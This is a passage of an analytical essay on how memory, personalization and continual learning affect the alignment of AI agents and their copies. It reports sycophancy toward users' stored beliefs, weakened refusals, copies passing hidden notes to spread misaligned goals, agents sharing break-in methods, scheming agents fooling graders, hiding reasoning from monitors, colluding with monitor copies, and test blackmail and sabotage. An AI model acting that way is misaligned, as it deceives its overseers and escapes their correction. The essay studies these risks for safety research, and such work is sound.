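These conversations were designed to mislead, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the median model among 18 gave in to a user's stored beliefs in 97 percent of test cases. That figure calls for even more caution, because they had searched for cases that made models fail. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) also finds that the effect of personalization on a model's independence of judgement depends on the role the model is playing.

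The change in tone looks more general, since turning memory on in *OP-Bench* (2026) made models' wording more deferential for users with very different backgrounds. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), personalised models also gave factual answers that fit a user's history instead of the truth. That history may itself be partly invented. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the evidence supported only 24 to 31 percent of the claims that models made about users. The models recognised most unwarranted inferences when asked directly but kept using them, and the models that stored the most rarely deleted any. An early wrong guess about a user could therefore affect how a copy behaves for months.

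Memory can make a model refuse more often or less often. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models truthful, harmless memories from ten invented users and then asked harmful questions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 14.5 percent of the time without memories and 24.5 to 29.3 percent of the time with them, depending on the memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 9.0 percent to between 21.4 and 30.9 percent. The increase was largest when the memories matched the subject of the request, such as memories of a user's money troubles followed by a question about financial crime. The memories seem to suggest an innocent reason for the request, so the novelist's assistant might come to answer questions about poison too freely.

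Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found roughly the opposite. Agents received 176 tasks, with or without a few sentences about the user's office job and hobbies. Agents usually completed fewer harmful tasks with the added text, and this was true of DeepSeek 3.2, which became less careful in the other study. The text also made some agents worse at harmless tasks. GPT-5.2's score on these fell from 62.3 to 55.7 percent, and to 51.9 percent when the user also mentioned a mental health condition. Most of these effects were modest, and not all remained significant after statistical correction. The two studies' results may differ because a hobby unrelated to a harmful request gives the agent no reason to excuse the request, but the studies also used different kinds of task.

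### The cost of finding one bad copy

If memory can make the same model either more or less careful, tests of the original are a poor guide to any particular copy. A developer could test a random sample of copies instead. Let p be the share of copies that have gone wrong, and assume that the test never makes a mistake. The chance that a sample of n copies includes at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

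If a fraction p of the copies has gone wrong, the developer has to test n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) copies for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When p is small, n is about 3/p. If 1 copy in 10,000 has gone wrong, that means testing about 30,000 copies. At 1,000 prompts per copy, the test requires 30 million answers, and the copies keep changing while it runs.

Real tests make mistakes, and one that catches only half of the bad copies needs a sample of 60,000. If it also wrongly flags one good copy in 1,000, testing the first 30,000 copies will produce about 30 false alarms and one or two real detections. Finding one bad copy doesn't locate the others, and a service with ten million users would have about 1,000.

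Developers could save effort by testing the copies most likely to be bad. If bad copies were ten times as common among those furthest from the original, a sample of 3,000 from that group would be enough. But the weak correlation in Paula and colleagues' reversed runs suggests that choosing by distance might select the wrong copies. If memories are stored as text, a program could search every user's notes instead of sampling, though this would somewhat reduce privacy. The program would have to recognise more than openly harmful notes, because the memories that weakened refusals in Guo and colleagues' tests were benign.

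### How a habit could spread

Copies can also become more alike. They may read the same memory, receive the same weight update, or learn from text that another copy wrote. As a fault spreads among copies, it becomes easier to find by sampling, but it can also do much more damage. For example, if a fault begins in 1 copy in 10,000 and its share doubles every week, more than 1 percent of copies have it after seven weeks, and a sample of about 240 will probably include a faulty copy.

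Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that the most dangerous values have an advantage in spreading between copies. A copy that wants lasting influence over the world would try to pass that aim on to later copies so that they would help achieve it, whereas a copy that merely prefers short answers has no reason to care what other copies prefer. Most aims that involve lasting influence are dangerous because they give an AI reasons to take power.

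Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AIs. Usually it does nothing important about this, but now and then it leaves a note for later copies in a memory that people can't read. The notes accumulate until the objection becomes a lasting goal. Tests before release could miss the objection because it was rare at the time.

A copy with a motive to spread a value can do so only if it already has a long-term goal, can write where others will read, and escapes notice. A memory system that keeps only notes that help with tasks would also favour useful habits over ambitious ones. Mallen's post calls the risk speculative. A 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, describes this as the most plausible near-term route to AI that consistently works against its developers. It still rates the route as quite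 unlikely with current models, because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

Keeping memories separate would contain such a spread, as would deleting them regularly. Mallen also suggests using the same model, without access to the memories, as a monitor. But separate memories make the sampling problem worse, because each one produces another distinct copy to check. With a single shared memory, a developer has fewer versions to test, but a fault in that memory would do more harm.

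### Personas and shared files

In the best-known case of spread between copies, users passed personas from one chatbot to another by sharing text. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas, mostly from ChatGPT 4o, that produced text about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. From about April 2025, users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that could recreate one particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona.

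Lopez read hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts but made no systematic count. The personas encouraged users to pass them on, which fits Mallen's argument, but users also enjoyed them and chose to post the files. New cases seem to have largely stopped after ChatGPT 4o disappeared, so that model's tendencies may have mattered more than the personas' ability to spread. *Persona Parasitology* points out that people have so far used the comparison with parasites mainly to describe the phenomenon, and asks what it would predict.

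Redwood Research gives a second example, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Grok could read posts by people and by Grok itself, so one conversation could influence the next. *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* attributes the episode to the large amount of toxic material there. If that is right, copying from people would be at least as important as copying between conversations.

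The same post describes incidents in 2026 in which separate runs of an agent used common files to share methods for breaking into systems, and in which summaries may have carried wrong assumptions from one context to the next. These cases show that know-how and mistakes can spread without people passing them on. The runs already had the same task, so the cases aren't evidence that a new goal can spread.

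### Traits hidden in numbers

Training one copy of a model on another's output can transmit a trait that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The new copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code, had it solve mathematics problems, and kept only the reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. A copy trained on that reasoning began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

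The effect generally failed when the two models had different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' theorem explains why a common origin matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ, and let g be the direction in which the output on some training example changes fastest. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ. One small training step to reduce this difference moves the student by

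α(g·Δ)g

where α is the learning rate. The part of this step that points along Δ is proportional to α(g·Δ)², which can't be negative. So the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst leaves it no further away in that direction, even if the example has nothing to do with owls. With a different starting point, the same g and Δ would no longer describe both models.

The theorem gives the direction of one small step but doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect after thousands of steps. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile in open models. It was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9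 percent without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9 percent.

Hidden transmission is therefore a less general danger than it first appeared, but this is only partly reassuring about personal assistants. A company that gave each user an adapter on the same base model, with the same opening instructions, would meet two of the conditions under which the effect is strongest. For a trait to spread, the copies would still have to train on each other's output. The tested traits were also simple, a limitation that Nature Asia mentions in its summary of the version published in Nature in 2026.

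| What spreads | How | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, methods and mistakes | Shared memories and files | Observed in products and incidents |
| Personas | Users post prompts and files | Observed, but nobody has measured how common it was |
| An offensive character | Public posts that a chatbot reads | Observed with Grok, with an uncertain cause |
| Preferences and broad misconduct | Training on another copy's filtered output | Observed in experiments, but fragile in open models |
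| A lasting wish for influence | Copies deliberately pass it on through memory or weights | Predicted |

### Copies of a brain-like AGI

Copies of a brain-like AGI would probably grow apart more deeply than copies of a language-model agent, because each would keep changing its world model and value function as it learned from its own experience. If one ran a hospital and another ran a mine, they would learn different things and might come to want different things. Their developer could return them to their common starting point only by erasing what they had learned. The pharmacist's and the novelist's assistants would become identical again once someone deleted their notes and any personal adapters.

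The values of the brain-like copies might stay closer together, though, because the copies would all have the same reward function. It would keep pulling their values towards the same target where their experiences were similar. Personal assistants that learn from their users' reactions have no common target, since the pharmacist rewards brevity and the novelist rewards praise. But if the shared reward function were flawed, it could lead every brain-like copy to the same mistake.

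Copies of a language model can share lessons through notes, which any copy can read, or through adapters, which fit every copy that still has the original weights. Two brain-like AGIs that had learned separately for years would probably store the same idea in different connections, so they might have to teach each other much as people do. With either kind of system, lessons can spread faster if someone duplicates a whole agent, because the new copy starts with everything the old one learned, including its values.

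The resemblance to brain-like AGI is therefore partial. Copies of today's models already differ in what they know, how readily they agree and what they refuse, but mostly because they are given different text, which can be removed, rather than because their weights differ.

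## Whether hybrid agents get the worst or the best of both designs

Today's agents have a partial version of every feature that makes brain-like AGI look dangerous. A hybrid agent combines several of these features. It could be safer than a brain-like AGI, or more dangerous than either a brain-like AGI or an ordinary language model.

### The case for hope and the case for worry

On the hopeful view, a hybrid agent starts with a large advantage because it learned human habits, including ordinary decency, by imitating people before anyone rewarded it for results. A brain-like AGI would start with a random value function and would have to get all its decency from its reward function. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

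Learning after release could make faults easier to fix. A model with fixed weights repeats a mistake in every session until its developer changes its instructions or releases a new version. If a hybrid agent handled a new situation badly, its developer could retrain it on that situation soon afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as a benefit, but warns that a method that teaches skills well may be worse at teaching values.

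Memory could also help an agent explain its past behavior. Some developers train models to confess misconduct, but a model may no longer have the relevant reasoning in its context when they ask about it. An honest agent with a record of its past could give a fuller answer. A commenter on the essay adds that people could make deals with an agent that remembers its commitments.

The pessimistic case is that a hybrid could lose the safety advantages of both designs. Testers can examine a fixed version of a language model, and a brain-like AGI has a reward function in a known place and parts with clear roles. A hybrid's test results would go out of date as its weights changed. Its aims would come from pretraining, several kinds of reward and its own notes, so its designers would have no single place to look them up or correct them.

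Heavy reinforcement learning has already made one model's honesty depend on its beliefs about its grader. Further training can weaken refusals, and researchers often can't predict how training on a narrow task will generalise. Some problems don't require continual learning. After Claude models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of the causes. A hybrid agent with the same fault could use what it learned in one break-in during the next.

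The two cases give mostly the same account of how a hybrid agent would work, but they differ on whether the character it starts with would survive what it learns.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes thinks the starting character will not matter in the end. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he sees only two practical ways for an AI to run an innovative company for years or found a new science. It can do what a skilled human would do, or want certain results and search for actions that produce them.

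Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, whether or not it comes from language models. In his view, if language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond what people have written, and somebody will eventually build superintelligence by another method that relies on consequentialist planning. If somebody does modify language models to go arbitrarily far beyond human data, the modification will have to give them the full power of consequentialist planning. Byrnes expects the first outcome but thinks the difference hardly matters.

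Byrnes uses "default" to mean what will happen unless researchers invent a way to prevent it. He argues that planning algorithms turn mild objectives into extreme ones. An AI that values a person's happiness will look for whatever makes that happiness most probable, and forcibly drugging the person might score very well. People plan too, but evolution gave them social instincts, which Byrnes takes as a sign that a technical solution probably exists. He isn't certain, because developing kindness may require growing up in a human body among other people, which would be impractical for an AI.

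### Whether imitation and ruthless planning are the only options

Byrnes accepts that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doubts it can produce superintelligence. A critic in the comments suggests two more routes. Developers could have a model think about a problem at great length, then train the next version on its best work. Or they could write an ordinary program that divides a large job into small ones and gives each to a language model.

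Byrnes replies that the first route would also train the model on its mistakes, which later versions would build on until the process descended into nonsense. He objects to the second route because it relies on keeping whole new sciences in a model's context. Both replies are about ability rather than safety. They have become less convincing since Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but the proof doesn't show that either route would be enough for superintelligence.

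Another critic points out that people constantly learn from surprises. Someone who sees a bridge sway in the wind changes their mind about the bridge without imitating anyone or planning anything. Byrnes answers that this explains how beliefs change, while his two options concern how actions are chosen, and knowing that a bridge sways doesn't determine what to do about it. His answer is fair, but it narrows his claim. If an agent's learning consists largely of updating beliefs, much of it need not make the agent more ruthless.

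A hybrid agent might also get its aims and limits from imitation and use planning only to find methods. One commenter notes that a planner maximises its own estimate of how good a predicted situation is, and that this estimate could depend on learned concepts such as promise-keeping or prudence. Such an agent could plan very well and still refuse to break a promise.

The same commenter recognizes that this could fail because a long search may find plans that the agent expects to keep a promise but that actually break it. However, a planner with this weakness would also design bridges that it wrongly predicts will stand. Developers therefore have to reduce the weakness to make the agent competent, and the same work might make its values more reliable. Nobody has shown that it would, but the possibility weakens the inference that an agent that plans by consequences will be ruthless by default.

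### Whether human-like goals could choose the new ideas

The second half of the dilemma depends on how an agent decides which new ideas to keep. In Byrnes's sealed box, the models had to select ideas by their results. He argues that such a test amounts to an objective, and that the more an agent learns from the test, the more the agent becomes a maximiser of that objective.

A commenter who works on continual learning describes an alternative in which agents learn as people do, by choosing subgoals that fit their values, working hard at them, and getting better at that kind of work. Suppose an agent wants to help patients and is looking for a drug that shrinks tumours in mice. It uses the results to choose which compounds to keep, but relies on its values to judge whether the project is worth doing and whether to report a side effect that would end it. If its success in the laboratory stops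 helping patients, the agent can notice and change direction. The commenter thinks this approach, together with continued character training, is more than 50 percent likely to produce nice AIs, but is somewhat less confident about superintelligence.

For this to work, continued training must not penalize the agent for acting on its values. If the agent is rewarded only for successful compounds, hiding side effects will raise its score, and each update will strengthen the hiding. Developers could also reward honesty, with other capable AIs as judges. One critic compares this to human evolution, in which people needed to convince others that they were good allies, and most did not become sociopaths.

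Byrnes objects that a clever enough ruthless agent could copy whatever an honest agent does whenever honesty pays, and break the rules only when it would get away with it. The critic answers that the attempt may cost more than it earns. Let g be the reward gained by breaking a rule unnoticed, L the loss if overseers notice, and q the chance that they do. Breaking the rule pays on average only if

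(1 − q) × g > q × L, or q < g / (g + L)

With g = 0.5 and L = 1, overseers need to catch only a third of attempts to remove the gain from indiscriminate rule-breaking. A selective agent is harder to deter. If one task in a hundred gives it a safe opportunity and it always recognises it, the agent gains 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per task over an honest agent. One failed attempt in every 200 tasks would cancel this tiny advantage. If the agent never fails, however, the arithmetic of spreading traits implies that its strategy would grow from 1 percent of attempts to half in about 920 updates. A single training run might end before then, but training that never ends would reach that point.

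The critic expects AIs to be easier to oversee than people are, because overseers can inspect an AI's internals, see everything it does and run experiments on it. Byrnes thinks a capable AI will recognise when it is in an experiment. He also expects that if inspection revealed a scheming AI, training a new one the same way would produce another schemer, and training the AI to pass the inspection would teach it to hide its thoughts. Byrnes's reply is plausible for an AI much more capable than its overseers, but less plausible if the overseers improve along with the AI, as the critic expects.

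Byrnes has named results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model purely by outcome-based reinforcement learning and got something that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model wasn't psychopathic after so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the base model could practically never reach, and the model still wasn't ruthless. A model that wasn't ruthless after more computing was spent on reinforcement learning than on pretraining would not be enough to count against his view, because the effects of pretraining might still dominate.

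### How quickly the starting character could fade

Byrnes expects the influence of pretraining to be "diluted away" as an agent learns for what amounts to centuries. He gives no figures, but an invented rate shows how this could happen. If each round of learning keeps 99.9 percent of the original influence, then

share left after n rounds = 0.999ⁿ

No single round makes a noticeable difference, but only 37 percent remains after 1,000 rounds, and under 1 percent after 5,000. At Cursor's pace of one update about every five hours, 1,000 rounds would take seven months and 5,000 nearly three years.

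The calculation assumes that every round removes the same proportion and that nothing puts the original influence back. Continued character training would break the second assumption. If a fraction c of the new influence in each round restored the original character, the formula would become

share left after n rounds = c + (1 − c) × 0.999ⁿ

and the share would never fall below c. Updates might also shrink as the agent runs out of easy things to learn. The last column below assumes that each round removes a proportion 1 percent smaller than the round before.

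| Rounds of learning | Every round removes 0.1% | The same, but a tenth of each update restores the original character | Each round removes less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 91.4% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 43.1% | 90.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 10.6% | 90.5% |

A company can also restart the count of rounds by replacing the agent with a newly trained model. If it did this every three months, each agent would go through only about 440 rounds, and 64 percent of the original influence would remain when it was replaced. Most AI companies release new models often enough that dilution over years is mainly a worry about future agents that nobody replaces.

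The formula's most important assumption is that every update weakens the agent's character equally. An agent could learn thousands of facts about time zones without becoming any less honest. If it judged new experiences by its existing values, learning might even strengthen those values. But a single round of training on insecure code has produced broad misconduct, so character can also change much faster than the formula predicts.

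Byrnes doubts that character training could keep restoring the original influence once the weights had moved far from their pretrained values. Developers could use a separate judge with fixed weights, but strong training against a fixed judge would teach the agent to fool it, and training gentle enough to avoid this might be too weak to correct an agent that had drifted far. Updating the judge along with the agent might help, though the judge could then drift too.

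### How well good behaviour lasts

Researchers have not yet run an experiment that tracks a model's character through thousands of rounds of learning. They have tested whether good behaviour survives the later stages of ordinary training, with mixed results.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to shape models' behavior during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1 percent of that text was invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well. The models then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The model trained without the invented documents chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with them chose it 9 percent of the time. On questions from a textbook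 that the invented documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

The difference remained after instruction training and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose badly 34 percent of the time and the other model 9 percent. The effect also persisted after further training on harmless material, which is encouraging for agents that learn from ordinary work. But it did not prevent the models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrow misconduct. Tice and colleagues did not test outcome-based reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most for hybrid agents.

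OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) filled that gap. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, another copy on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training. On the scenario questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on the documents behaved about equally well. On agentic tasks, such as impossible coding problems that gave the copies a reason to cheat, all three had about the same average score.

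This suggests that what a model learns from documents can fade, or fail to carry over to new situations, once heavy training on results begins. It doesn't show that the training made the model ruthless. On all but one of the conversation tests, the copies behaved better as reinforcement learning went on. That counts against a simple version of the dilution argument. But a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on such tests, and OpenAI did not control for models recognising that they were being tested.

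In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that generalizes better. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted temptation, which reduced the rate of bad choices only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

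A set of conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice matched the larger set's result with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a separate, broader assessment, even though it never had to resist temptation itself in these conversations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without a similar improvement elsewhere, which could make a model look safer than it is.

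Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also targeted harmless behaviour. A harder test would have used months of rewards for sales or working code. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward in environments that encourage it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported early success with AI agents that find ways to correct other models' alignment failures, but it also did not test whether those gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

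By December 2026, Anthropic's own overall assessment was cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment fits the failures in the earlier experiments better than the successes, and it comes from a company that has reason to want character training to work. Narrow lessons are a particular problem for a hybrid agent, because it will keep meeting situations that its character training did not cover and learning from them.

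The evidence therefore doesn't fully support either case. Good behaviour can survive some later training, and teaching a model reasons seems to work better than teaching it correct answers. But nobody has shown that good behaviour survives long training on results in the settings where agents work.

### How the features combine

Suppose an insurance company keeps updating its claims agent's weights according to how much money the agent saves. The agent learns to look for reasons to reject claims, at first only in doubtful cases. While reviewing its work, it concludes that its purpose is to protect the company's money, and it applies that purpose to every claim. It then saves the conclusion in a memory that the company's other agents read, and the agent that answers customers' questions becomes less willing to tell them what they are owed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*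 describes this general sequence, in which an agent picks up a bad goal in one context, broadens it through reflection and passes it on.

If each of the three steps had a 10 percent chance and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would happen once in a thousand cases. The steps probably aren't independent, because giving all the agents the same opaque weight updates would make the first change harder to notice and would spread it automatically.

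Lasting memory also makes reward-seeking more serious. A model without memory has to work out what its grader wants in every session, but an agent with memory could record that a certain reviewer reads only the summary and use this in every later job. In an extreme case, an agent might learn how its reward mechanism works and take control of it, which researchers call wireheading. The essay agrees with a commenter that continual learning makes this more likely, though an agent can learn continually without access to its own reward.

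Planning is harder to supervise if the agent's memory is unreadable. A monitor can check an agent's plans if the agent must write them down. If the agent could instead store internal activations and retrieve them later without producing text, it could continue a hidden line of reasoning indefinitely. This would add to an existing problem. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

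Monitoring can make things worse if the agent sees how the monitor scores its actions and learns from those scores, because it is then in effect training to get past the monitor. Developers could instead use another copy of the agent as the monitor. A copy without the agent's memories would know less than the agent it was watching, but a copy that had them might exchange signals with the agent that people could not detect.

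| Combination | What can go wrong | Design choice that keeps the features apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking and lasting memory | The agent collects knowledge of how to satisfy or fool its graders | Keep scores and monitors' verdicts out of what the agent remembers and learns from |
| Planning and opaque updates | The agent develops long plans that nobody can read | Store memories as text, and require written reasoning when the agent uses them |
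| Drift and shared memory | One copy's bad conclusion changes all the others | Give copies separate memories, or let only people edit the shared one |
| Outcome rewards and endless training | Even a slight advantage for cheating has time to spread | Return regularly to a tested version |

Developers could also delay each update until a monitor has approved the action that led to it, and discard the update if the monitor objects. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't reduce the agent's ability much. However, an agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files could reproduce itself elsewhere by copying them, without stealing any weights. The essay still rates opaque shared memories as more dangerous than text memories.

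An agent with fixed weights, separate text memories and no access to its scores would keep most of the advantages in the hopeful case. An agent that updated weights shared by all its copies, based only on results, would have most of the problems in the pessimistic case. Both would be hybrid agents, so the label by itself is a poor guide to the risk. Commercial pressure could still push developers towards the second design if it learned much better.

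### What surveyed researchers expect

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is part of a series of essays on continual learning whose writers surveyed AI safety researchers before publishing it. They reported the answers of nine researchers and describe the survey as fairly low-effort. Respondents could also skip questions, so the survey is better evidence of the range of views than of what the field thinks.

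The respondents' answers varied widely, with all of them on the same side of the midpoint for only 3 of 18 numerical questions. One point of agreement was that continual learning will give attackers more ways to make a model harmful through training. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50 percent chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. But four of six thought the first transformative AIs (AIs that could do the work of most full-time jobs or earn over half of the world's wages) would more likely than not be such agents.

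Eight of nine respondents expected language-model agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected reflection to change the goals of early transformative agents significantly. One respondent thought reflection was most likely to start when an agent's tendencies conflicted or when its goals didn't make clear what to do in a new situation. The same respondent thought an agent with a single unified goal would have less reason to replace it. Another thought continual learning would make an AI's motives much harder to predict, and compared the task to predicting human cultural evolution.
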